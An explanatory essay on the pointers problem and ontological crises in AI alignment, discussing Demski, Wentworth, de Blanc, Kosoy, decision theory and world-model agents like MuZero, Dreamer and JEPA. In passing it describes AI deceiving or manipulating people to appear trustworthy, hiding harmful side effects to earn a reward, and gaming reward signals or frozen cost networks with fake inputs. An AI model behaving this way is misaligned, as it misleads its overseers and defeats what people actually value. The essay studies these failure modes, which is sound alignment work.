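Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. A model that links every pair of five symptoms needs ten connections, while a model with one latent variable behind them needs only five, so it is easier to store and use. But a person who adopts the simpler model also comes to believe in an additional fact, which could in principle vary even if all five symptoms stayed the same, and that fact may then be what they care about.

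Suppose people can understand only the simple model and want to eliminate depression. An AI understands all the links between the symptoms, which ought to make it better at helping, but its model has no variable for depression. It could try to convince people that depression is gone, but that would be deception. It could plan with the human model, but then it would not use its better understanding. A third option, which Demski attributes to Wentworth, is to find the most faithful translation between the two models and pursue the translated values.

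Demski thinks this is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to recognise that and fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He also sees no strong reason for the person being helped to want a translation. To that person, depression is real and the question is whether the AI is reducing it. The person can watch the AI, examine its design, and judge whether its estimates track the truth.

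Demski therefore asks for a robust correlation, according to the person's own beliefs, between the AI's estimate of the latent variable and the variable's true value. If the target were a correlation with the person's estimate, the AI could achieve it by fooling the person. The person doesn't have to think their own judgement is the best available. Most people would defer to a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments.

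Suppose a woman believes that the AI correctly judges whether someone is depressed 95% of the time, that she does so 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Before either judges a particular patient, she thinks depression and recovery equally likely. If the AI then judges that the patient has recovered and she judges that he has not, the odds in favour of recovery are (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.8) = 4.75, a probability of about 83%. Given her own beliefs, she should accept the AI's judgment, and she doesn't need a map from its variables to hers to do so.

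Under Demski's standard, people judge whether the AI is trustworthy instead of searching for a translation, which is a kind of judgement they at least have practice making. But they can be wrong about whom to trust, and an AI that gained their trust by manipulation would seem to them to meet the standard. Meeting it also doesn't guarantee that the AI has the variable objectively right. Demski accepts this because hidden variables may not objectively exist, in which case it is up to people to decide what would count as a better model of them.

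Wentworth and Demski also disagreed about this in the comments on the original post. Demski argued that nobody should impose from outside a general method of matching models, because the right way to handle a mismatch depends on the preferences of the person concerned. Wentworth thought a general method probably exists. It would report an error when a concept such as "ghost" has no counterpart, which would meet Demski's demand for graceful failure. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

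### When the valued thing does not exist

Readers had wondered why ghosts posed a difficulty, since nobody has to please ghosts that don't exist. Demski revised the example to describe a person whose whole morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. An AI could still handle this case if the person's beliefs already determined how they would respond to learning that the ghosts don't exist, because it could infer that response and act on it. The problem is hard when the person would not trust their own response.

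Such a person might keep the old rules and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and keep only what remained, such as physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI that simply predicted the person's first reaction would be choosing among these options for them, when they need help thinking it through.

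One commenter doubted that this would be common. Most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. That is plausible for most people, and it suggests that how severe a mismatch is depends on how many values rely on the missing variable. Another commenter pointed out that the values may be unclear even in mild cases. A person who burns incense for ghosts may also be following custom, or may like incense, and whether an AI should keep lighting it depends on which explanation it accepts.

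### Finding a variable and making an AI care about it

Under Wentworth's post, one commenter asked whether the pointers problem combined two separate problems. The commenter argued that an advanced AI would probably understand what people mean by their words, and so would already have the right variables. Making it care about them would be a "motivation problem". We might talk with an alien until we fully agree on what human happiness is, and the alien might still not care about it. That problem seems quite different from the difficulty of helping a child who believes in ghosts.

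Wentworth answered that a variable can exist in an AI's model without anyone having a pointer to it. To build a training signal around the variable, people would still need to know which one it is and how the model represents it. He imagined an AI trained to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand perfectly what the person wants and still supply a design whose side effects the person will notice only after pressing the button.

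The commenter replied that a "pointer" would then be a different thing for every kind of mind. For an alien that obeys any command it understands, an English sentence is enough. An alien that learns from rewards needs labelled examples. A third could acquire human values only through surgery, so the surgeon would have to find the right neurons, and a fourth only through millennia of selective breeding. If all of these count as pointers, the word seems to cover an entire plan for alignment.

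Wentworth thought all four cases require specifying what people want and nothing else. The sentence must include everything the alien would not guess, the examples must reward the right thing, and the neurons must be the right ones. He described the pointers problem as specifying what we mean well enough that someone could use the specification to get an AI to do it, assuming we already know how to make an AI follow a specification.

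Much of the commenter's point holds under that assumption, since following the specification becomes a separate problem. The remaining task is to pick out a concept the system already understands, before making the system care about it. The alien in the commenter's example understands happiness and doesn't care about it, but we might also be unable to tell which part of its brain represents happiness, or which rewards would single it out. Wentworth's original definition made the confusion easy because it covered both what corresponds to a latent variable and how to make that into an objective.

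### Two agents at one time, one agent at two times

A later review of Wentworth's post called the pointers problem very similar to de Blanc's, apart from the kind of model and the number of agents. In both problems, the values refer to variables in one model, but the agent plans with another. De Blanc's agent translates its values from its old model to its new one. In the pointers problem, a person and an AI have different models at the same time, and the AI needs a translation of the person's values.

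An AI translating a person's values into its own model has less information than an agent translating its own values into a new model. De Blanc's procedure takes both models and the old utilities as given and assumes the actions and observations stay the same. An AI has no direct access to a person's model or utility function, and its sensors and abilities differ from the person's. But the person can still answer questions and object to mistakes, whereas an agent that has replaced its model may have nobody to ask.

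A person and an AI can also disagree about facts. De Blanc's single agent has accepted its new model, but a person may not accept the AI's. Demski gives the example of an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. Even with a perfect copy of the person's utility function, it could make plans that the person has good reason to distrust. He concludes that the AI should also learn the person's prior, meaning their beliefs before seeing the evidence, which determine how they would respond to it. An AI with the right prior would adopt a scientific model exactly when the person would have reason to. Because actual human beliefs are often irrational, he means the prior that people would endorse on reflection.

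A related proposal in the review treats the person as still learning. The person starts with a loose ontological model, which leaves much about the world unspecified, and a reward function r on its states. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to those of the loose model, so the reward under that hypothesis is r∘ι. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but the agent never has to search for the map, because each hypothesis already includes one. The drawback is that the loose model can never change, so the agent must always interpret the world in that model's terms.

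The reviewer argues that an AI given the reward function and prior of a person who already acts almost optimally could still do better than that person, because the AI has different ways of observing and acting. For example, it has access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

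## What the two problems assume, and about which agent

De Blanc's agent and Wentworth's idealised person both have a world model and a separate utility function. It is tempting to conclude that a machine without those parts would escape both problems, but that depends on whether each premise describes the machine or the person. There are five premises:

1. An agent's predictions come from a model with identifiable variables.
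2. Its values are a function of those variables alone.
3. It makes choices by consulting that function.
4. It can replace the model while the function stays fixed.
5. The agent giving help and the agent receiving it use different models.

| Premise | Ontological crisis | Pointers problem |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions come from a model with identifiable variables | True of the AI | True of the person |
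| Values are a function of those variables alone | True of the AI | True of the person |
| Choices come from consulting that function | True of the AI | Not needed |
| The model changes and the function doesn't | True of the AI | Not needed |
| Helper and helped use different models | Not needed | True of the AI and the person |

An ontological crisis can occur only if all four premises hold. For example, an agent might try to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If its utility function didn't depend on the movements of atoms, it could drop atoms from its model and keep its values. If it never consulted the function, it would go on acting as before. If its values changed whenever its model did, there would be no old function left to translate.

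The pointers problem assumes less. Wentworth's idealised person consults a utility function, but the problem doesn't depend on that. A woman who wants her friend to be happy, and who buys him presents out of habit, still cares about a latent variable in her model. Anyone who wants to help her has to find out what that variable corresponds to, even if she never changes her mind about anything.

Wentworth assumes very little about the AI. In *The Pointers Problem*, he asks what in the environment or in another model corresponds to the variables in a person's world model, so his question applies even if the AI has no world model. Suppose a developer trains a policy to choose presents and rewards it whenever the friend smiles in a photograph. The policy has no utility function, so it can't undergo de Blanc's crisis. But the developer has still rewarded smiles, and the woman wanted happiness.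 Building an AI without a utility function removes premises of the ontological crisis but doesn't solve the human half of the pointers problem.

Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned that an AI that represents a person's values as a latent variable in its own model could get those values wrong if the model is wrong. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the person's model may be wrong too. He compares an AI that lacks any notion of the person's latent variables to one that is supposed to imitate a text-search program but has no access to text.

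Some approaches to alignment avoid the pointers problem because they don't try to give an AI people's values. Demski's post on *The Pointers Problem* notes that the framing assumes an interest in getting an AI to learn those values or in loading them into it. An AI that purely imitates people doesn't have to work out what they value, which may be why Wentworth exempts it. He traces its other problems largely to the shortcomings of people, especially in groups.

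### A model with the values in the person

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical version of the human half. A person watches an AI and gives feedback, and the aim is to infer what the person values. A trajectory ξ is the full sequence of states and actions. The person's ontology λ gives the strength of each feature ω in that trajectory, and R(ω) is how much the person likes the feature. The value of the trajectory is

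G(ξ) = Σω λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

The person may be unable to work out these strengths. If the trajectory is an attempted proof and the feature is correctness, for example, it may take more mathematics than the person knows. The feedback therefore depends on ε(o), the feature strengths that the person believes are present after seeing observation o:

feedback(o) = Σω ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. A learning algorithm that doesn't account for their beliefs will infer that they want the hand in front of the ball. One that accounts for their belief that they were seeing a grasp can infer that they want the hand to grasp the ball. Neither inference requires the AI to have a utility function.

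Even if the person's beliefs are known exactly, their feedback may not determine their values. Suppose the person cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it is gentle, and every video either shows both or seems to. The feedback for each video is 3. The person may value grasping at 3 and gentleness at 0, or grasping at 1 and gentleness at 2. A rough grasp would be worth 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so feedback on a video that the person believes shows a rough grasp would distinguish them. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the combinations of features that the person believes the videos show can produce every combination possible in the environment.

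Nobody can write down a real person's features, but a different model can stand in for the person's if a linear map Ψ turns its features into the person's, both for what happens and for what the person believes is happening. The person's values then apply to the substitute model's features through Ψ, just as de Blanc's old utilities apply to new states through φ. If the substitute model also leaves no ambiguity, the feedback determines G without anyone specifying the person's own features. This shows that a difference between models is harmless when a good enough translation exists. The result depends on these conditions, and the proposal to build such a model from a large pretrained network is preliminary.

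### Utility functions supplied by an observer

The premise that an agent consults its utility function is stronger than it may look, because much of decision theory does without it. As Easwaran explains in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), the orthodox view of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey starts with preferences, although people often apply the theory by starting with probabilities and utilities and working out what an agent should prefer. On the standard interpretation of the orthodox view, probabilities and utilities are "mere mathematical constructs" made out of preferences. If someone's preferences don't fit a calculation of expected utility, the person hasn't made a mistake, because the numbers in the calculation weren't that person's probabilities and utilities.

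An as-if utility function of this sort can't have an ontological crisis of its own, because the theorist who constructs it also chooses its domain, the set of outcomes it assigns numbers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that Savage's theory is neutral about what the states and outcomes are. They may be everything logically possible, what the decision-maker recognises, or what some modeller recognises.

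An agent in de Blanc's corridor could have no utility function and follow a single rule, "move right". An observer who thinks there are four cells can describe it with a utility of 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. When the corridor turns out to have five cells, the observer has to write a new function, while the agent keeps moving right. Its rule doesn't depend on any input that has disappeared, so the agent has nothing to translate.

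But the observer can't work out the new function from the old choices. In a four-cell corridor, an agent that wants to be at the right end behaves exactly like one that wants to be three steps from the left end. In a five-cell corridor, the first goes to cell 5 and the second stops at cell 4.

More data about the old outcomes would not reveal the utility of a new one. The walker with the umbrella had utilities of 0 for being wet, 5 for being dry but encumbered and 10 for being dry and free. Savage's theorem would fix these numbers, up to scale and zero point, if the observer knew the walker's preferences over every act that leads to those outcomes. If a shop then starts selling a raincoat that keeps the walker dry but too hot, utilities of 1 and 9 for this outcome fit all the earlier preferences equally well. If the walker turns out to be indifferent between the raincoat and a gamble with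 a 70% chance of being dry and free and a 30% chance of being wet, the raincoat outcome has a utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The old preferences did not imply this indifference.

The same gap affects an AI that is learning about people. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls it the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. Those predictions can be right or wrong because a person has attitudes about the unobserved cases, or at least can form them. If an agent only follows a rule, there may be no fact about which of the observer's ways of extending the rule to new cases is correct.

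The as-if reading has opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that inference to the best explanation favours treating the expected-utility representation as uncovering the beliefs and desires that produce an agent's preferences. Easwaran develops a theory in which probability and utility come first and determine what an agent ought to prefer. On a view like his, an agent can have a utility function and fail to act on it, and the function could lack a value for some new outcome. So the argument protects a system from an ontological crisis only if the utility function is merely a description. Whether real networks contain something more is an empirical question.

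### Changing the model and keeping the function

Decision theorists have studied a milder version of de Blanc's change of model under the name "awareness growth", in which someone learns of a state or outcome they had never considered. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it called Reverse Bayesianism, which says that learning of a new possibility should not change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If a walker who thinks rain 30% likely and dry weather 70% likely learns about hail and gives it a probability of 10%, they should lower the probability of rain to 27% and of dry weather to 63%. Several philosophers dispute this rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

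The rule doesn't determine how bad hail is. It also relies on the old possibilities surviving, and when quantum theory replaces atoms, there may be no old states whose ratios the agent could preserve. An agent could at least prepare for surprises. Chloé de Canson argues that a decision-maker should give some positive probability to relevant possibilities they are not yet aware of, and Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest estimating how likely and how good these are from past experiences of becoming aware of new possibilities. This might make an agent suitably cautious before its model changes, but a single number for "something unforeseen" doesn't help it translate particular values afterwards.

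Values and models may not separate so cleanly. Reinforcement-learning accounts of the mind suggest that we represent how rewarding outcomes are and how much reward our actions should bring, and a straightforward view identifies our values with these representations. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this view is incomplete for people and other animals, and that we should also look for values in the space of possibilities. If she is right, someone who adopts a new ontology may lose some values outright, as well as the inputs to others. Translating only the reward function would then miss part of what the person cared about.

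### Values over observations

Decision theory offers alternatives to the premise that values depend only on a model's latent variables, and the simplest is to define utility over observations. De Blanc cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. Such an agent never has an ontological crisis, and de Blanc grants that people and other animals rely partly on a similar kind of reinforcement. But he objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and he warns that an artificial agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

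Another drawback appears when we return to the woman and the scarf. The twin of her utility function, which depends only on actions and observations, gave 0.75 to giving the scarf and seeing a smile. That figure assumed that her friend smiles 30% of the time when a present disappoints him. Suppose she replaces her model with one in which the figure is 60%. The probability that a smiling friend is happy is now

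(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

With a utility function over his happiness, she would value the smile at 0.6. The twin still values it at 0.75 because that number came from the old model. A utility function over observations stays defined when the model changes, but only because it keeps the old model's interpretation of the evidence.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who also wrote the review comparing Wentworth's problem with de Blanc's, proposes an intermediate approach in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. The agent doesn't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment with an experiment, which may require giving something up. The reward is no longer a function of the observation history, so the agent has a reason to find out what is really happening. Kosoy proves a regret bound for this setting, which limits how much an agent loses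 by having to learn. But the designer still has to specify the reward that the experiments estimate, which is the original source of the difficulty with latent variables.

### Incomplete preferences

A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but people often can't. Easwaran gives the example of someone who prefers life in the army in some ways and life in the priesthood in others, and has no overall ranking of the two. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly doubted that people have unique, well-defined values. Wentworth agreed that human values are probably only a partial order, in which some pairs of options have no ranking, but replied that we can represent a partial order as a set of complete ones, as if the person were a committee of agents that each maximised a different utility function. Every member of the committee still cares about latent variables, so the pointers problem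 remains.

That reply seems right, although incomplete preferences give an agent another way to handle a doubtful translation. The corridor agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3 is now in the new middle cell, where staying is worth 0 or 1 depending on the translation. It could move to new cell 4, which corresponds to old cell 3 under both translations. If the move subtracts 0.6 from the value of 1 for being there, moving is worth 0.4 under either translation.

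De Blanc's φ averages the translations and values the middle cell at 0.496, so the agent stays. An agent that keeps both utility functions can instead choose the option with the greatest minimum expected utility, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and calls arguably much too cautious. By that rule the agent moves, because 0.4 is better than a possible 0. The agent still needs a list of candidate translations, which incomplete preferences do not provide.

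### Utilities of events

Demski makes a more radical proposal in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a computable function that assigns each world a number. If the agent cares about beauty, the function must contain a beauty-detector that works on quarks. An agent that knows every physical fact also can't be uncertain about what is good. Demski admits that he has not seen anyone lay out and defend this view in writing, so he may be attacking a straw man.

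His alternative builds on work by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, and gives utilities to events instead of worlds. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "he likes the scarf", and the agent doesn't need to specify everything else in the universe. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The values of events have to fit together by an averaging rule. If A and B can't both happen, then

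U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the woman thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that her friend will love the scarf, which has a utility of 10, and a probability of 0.6 that he will merely like it, which has a utility of 2. The utility of "he loves it or likes it" is

(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 4

In the reductive view, she would derive all three utilities from the utilities of complete worlds. In Demski's view, she can start with the utilities of the events and only has to keep them coherent. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

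Two readers of the post looked for this in their own thinking and disagreed. One said he considers how good and how likely various outcomes are, which is closer to the ordinary theory. The other found no separation between beliefs and values when he chose between a videogame, work and playing the piano. What felt like a change in his values was usually a change in what he expected to happen. Introspection is weak evidence about how a mind works, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat it as obvious that people have a separate utility function.

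Assigning utilities to events reduces the need to rebuild them all when the theory of physics changes, because "he likes the scarf" can keep its value whatever he is made of. But the averaging rule doesn't determine how to extend values to finer distinctions. Suppose the woman realises that her friend might like the scarf for its colour or for its warmth, and thinks each has a probability of 0.3. The two utilities must average 2, but they could be 2 and 2, 4 and 0, or 10 and −6.

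The rule also doesn't help when a valued thing turns out not to exist. Jeffrey's theory covers only propositions that the agent considers possible. Once someone is certain that there are no ghosts, "the ghosts are happy" no longer has a utility, and the person faces the same problem that Wentworth's example starts with. An AI that tried to learn such values from preferences would face a further difficulty. Bolker's theorem is weaker than Savage's, so the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

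Demski's other reason for giving up utility functions over worlds is that some reasonable preferences are not computable. Suppose someone gets a utility of 10 if they ever press a button and −10 if they never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can never confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, so it can't compute the utility of that world. An agent that assigns utilities to events only needs a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can update each day.

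### Kosoy's objection and a fixed model

Kosoy also reviewed Demski's post. She agreed that it is a mistake to define values over the best current physics, but thought that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offered at most a hint of a solution. In her view, a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and how it changes their utilities when it observes something, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hoped to get this from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Kosoy thought he had not shown that it would work.

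Suppose someone picks a computer program at random. If the program halts after n steps, a machine presses a button on day n. We can compute the probability of any finite stretch of this history, but not the probability that the machine ever presses the button, because that would require solving the halting problem. So utilities of events can be uncomputable.

Kosoy's own proposal keeps the utility function and permanently fixes its domain, which is the loose ontological model from her review of Wentworth's post. Every detailed hypothesis must refine this model. Suppose the loose model has two states, "friend happy" and "friend unhappy", with rewards of 1 and 0, and requires only that the probability of a scarf making the friend happy be between 0.3 and 0.9. One hypothesis describes his brain with three states, A, B and C, and comes with a map that counts A and B as happy and C as unhappy,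 so A and B each get a reward of 1. It predicts that after receiving the scarf he will be in A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The probability that he is happy is then 0.6, which is within the range, so the hypothesis is a refinement. A hypothesis that gave a probability of 0.95 would not qualify.

An agent like this can learn neuroscience or particle physics without an ontological crisis because it never discards the model its values depend on. This rejects the premise that an agent replaces its whole model, but it places a burden on the designer who writes the loose model. If that model assumes that ghosts exist, the agent can't adopt a hypothesis without them. If the model allows for their absence, the designer has to decide in advance how much to value a world without ghosts.

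Demski worried that an agent with such a loose model would fear every unusual experiment, because it would have to allow for any microscopic effect. Kosoy answered that the uncertainty belongs to the loose model, while the agent's prior consists of refinements of that model, which can make definite predictions.

He also doubted that one fixed model could contain everything people value. He gave the example of someone who thinks sometimes like a classical economist and sometimes like a hippie. The two outlooks are largely about different things, and reconciling them takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy replied that no natural mathematical principle should be expected to reconcile them. Her theory describes ideal agents, and people are only partly coherent, so she would treat human preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change. The fixed model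 then describes only how a designer might build an AI. The AI would still have to predict what happens to the values of the person it is meant to help when that person's view of the world changes.

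## Learned systems that keep a world model and a reward function apart

Some trained systems have the parts that an ontological crisis requires. Their designers build one network to predict what will happen and another to score the predicted outcomes, and training sets the weights of both.

### MuZero and Dreamer

In these systems, an encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the current situation. A dynamics network takes the latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state. A small network called the reward head predicts the reward from the latent state. By repeating these two predictions, the system can estimate the rewards a series of actions would bring without performing them.

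DeepMind's MuZero learned chess, shogi and Go in this way without knowing the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of imagined latent states, with 800 simulations per move in board games. The worth of a two-step path is

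r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, v is a prediction of all the reward after them, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the rewards are 0 and 1, and v is 5, the path is worth 0 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95.

Training optimizes MuZero's latent state to predict only the reward, the value v, and the policy, meaning the moves that the search tends to recommend. The state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. If the colour of the sky in a video game never affects the score or the best move, the state can omit it.

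De Blanc's agent adopts a new ontology because it predicts better, regardless of what the agent values. Rewards shape MuZero's ontology from the start, so training is unlikely to remove a distinction that affects them. But this dependence on reward makes the pointers problem worse for anyone whose values differ from the reward. If a designer rewards smiles, the model needs a variable for the friend's happiness only when that variable helps predict future smiles. Otherwise, the model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the woman with the scarf cares about.

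Dreamer, from Google DeepMind, retains more because it is also trained to reconstruct its observations from the latent state. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third generation, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. An actor network chooses actions, a critic estimates future reward, and both learn from short sequences that the world model generates. In the real environment, the actor picks each action without looking ahead, so the agent uses its reward predictor only for learning. MuZero also played Atari games well when it skipped the search and used only its policy network. Even a system with separate parts may therefore make many of its choices without using the part that scores outcomes.

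*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) separates the parts further. Its agent, Dreamer 4, first learns to predict video, then fits a reward head to rewards recorded in a dataset, and finally trains a policy entirely inside the world model. The researchers blocked information about the current task from reaching the part that predicts video, so the task can't directly change the predictions. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training.

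### A crisis in two dimensions

Suppose a household robot's latent state z has two numbers. The first is 1 if a cup is upright and 0 if it is on its side. The second is 1 if a lamp is on, 0 if it is dimmed and −1 if it is off. The owner wants the cup upright and doesn't care about the lamp, so the reward head has learned the weights w = (1, 0). Its reading is w·z, found by multiplying each weight by the matching number in z and adding the results. When the cup is upright and the lamp is dimmed, z = (1, 0) and the reading is 1.

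The developers then retrain the encoder and the dynamics network on new video, without rewards, but don't change the reward head. The new latent state contains the same information but is rotated by 90 degrees, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The robot predicts as well as before and nothing in the room has changed, but the reward head now outputs 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

| Situation | Old z | New z | Correct reward | Old head, new z | Head refitted to the first row only |
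|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright, lamp dimmed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup upright, lamp off | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cup upright, lamp on | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cup on its side, lamp off | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the old head, the robot would now turn off the lamp and ignore the cup. De Blanc's utility function is undefined on the new states, and Dai's robot crashes when its inputs disappear. But a reward head outputs a number for any z of the right length, so its failure would be harder to notice.

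The two models in this example are isomorphic, which is the easiest case for de Blanc's method. Anyone who had kept the old encoder could run the same images through both encoders, work out the rotation and change the weights to (0, 1). Adjusting the weights would be harder if the new encoder had merged some old states or split others, because there might be no exact translation.

Retraining the head on reward would also work, but only for situations in which the robot receives rewards. Suppose the owner gives rewards only when the cup is upright and the lamp is dimmed. The new latent state is then always (0, 1). Gradient descent, the usual learning method, changes a weight only if the number it multiplies isn't zero, so it raises the second weight to 1 and leaves the first at 1. The refitted head, with weights (1, 1), gives the correct reward in the situation it was trained on, but it still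 gives the robot an extra point for turning off the lamp. To correct both weights, the owner would also have to give a reward of 0 in a situation like the one in the last row. If nobody supplies rewards after the robot is sold, the head keeps its old weights.

Existing systems mostly avoid this problem. MuZero and DreamerV3 train the encoder and the reward predictor together while rewards keep arriving, so the two change in step. Dreamer 4 normally freezes its world model and reward head before training the policy by reinforcement learning. Its developers note that anyone who keeps adjusting the model at that stage must also keep training the reward predictions so that they continue to work. These systems therefore have separate parts, but they don't meet the premise that the model changes while the reward function stays fixed.

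### A cost that never changes

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a design that does seem to meet it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules: perception, a world model, a cost, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that prepares the others for each task. The cost module measures the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and not trainable. It covers things like damage to the agent and breaches of fixed rules, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares it to basic needs such as hunger. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts the future intrinsic cost.

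In Meta AI's example of planning, the actor minimises the cost of a predicted latent state. The world model learns from video and experience, so the meaning of the numbers in that state can change while the intrinsic cost stays the same. In a critique of the proposal, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked how an immutable module could work with latent variables that keep changing as the system learns. Retraining the critic wouldn't help, because it learns from the intrinsic cost and would copy its mistakes.

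The designers could freeze the perception module and the world model's latent state, but then the agent could never learn a better ontology. Alternatively, the intrinsic cost could take raw video as its input. Byrnes considered a version in which people rate videos for signs of human happiness and the designers freeze a network trained on the ratings. The network's input format would stay the same, but an agent might learn to lower its cost by making videos that fool the network. This is the familiar drawback of defining utility over observations. LeCun's proposal left much of the cost module unspecified, so it shows where a crisis could occur in a learned system but doesn't establish that one would.

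### Goals given as images

Many planners based on LeCun's ideas have no reward head at all. They use his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the latent state of a future observation without trying to reconstruct the pixels. A user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system encodes it with the same encoder it uses for everything else. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) writes the planning objective as

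‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the latent state predicted after T actions and z_g is the latent state of the goal image. The planner looks for the actions that make this squared distance as small as possible.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied a similar method to robot arms after training a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video without rewards. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arms reached a target position in every trial. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, the researchers had to provide two intermediate goal images as well as the final one.

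A goal image still works after the rotation that made the reward head fail, provided the system encodes the image again with the new encoder. If the old encoder maps both the predicted state and the goal image to (1, 0), the distance between them is 0. The new encoder maps both to (0, 1), so the distance is still 0. If the system kept the old encoding of the goal, (1, 0), its squared distance from the correct state, now (0, 1), would be 2.

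Other changes to the encoder can still alter the agent's choices. Suppose plan A leaves a cup one unit from its place in the goal image, while plan B puts the cup in the right place but changes the lighting by half a unit. The squared distances are 1 and 0.25, so the agent chooses B. If retraining triples the scale on which the latent state measures lighting, the squared distances become 1 and 2.25, and the agent chooses A even though the user still wants the same thing. The encoder determines how much each difference from the goal image matters. This is a realistic worry, since *LeWAM* (2026) cites earlier evidence that JEPAs can favour irrelevant features that persist over time.

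According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that LeJEPA, a version of JEPA, can recover the true variables behind its observations, up to a rotation. Planning with the recovered variables then gives the same actions as planning with the true ones. The proof requires the variables to follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the training data to cover the possible states evenly. When the researchers sampled the positions of a simulated two-joint arm evenly, the model's latent state accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. With data from an agent pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%.

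Even under ideal conditions, two encoders could be equally faithful but differ by a rotation, and a reward head fitted to one would give wrong rewards when used with the other. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) trains the latent state to agree with measured physical states, which might help fix what the latent values represent. Instruments can measure a cup's position but not whether a friend is happy, and a goal image can show only that he is smiling.

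### Byrnes's model of brain-like AGI

Byrnes has worked out what keeping the world model and reward function apart might mean for a future AI that has broadly human-level abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and learns the way he thinks the brain does. He considers this kind of AGI a different kind of algorithm from a language model, whose abilities he attributes mainly to imitation.

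In his model, a "thought generator" uses a learned world model to generate thoughts and plans. Learned "thought assessors" evaluate them, and one assessor estimates how good or bad a thought is overall. The programmers write a "steering subsystem" that supplies the actual rewards. When a plan turns out better or worse than expected, the assessors change their estimates for the concepts involved in it. The agent keeps thoughts that score well and drops the others, so its goals are attached to concepts in its own world model.

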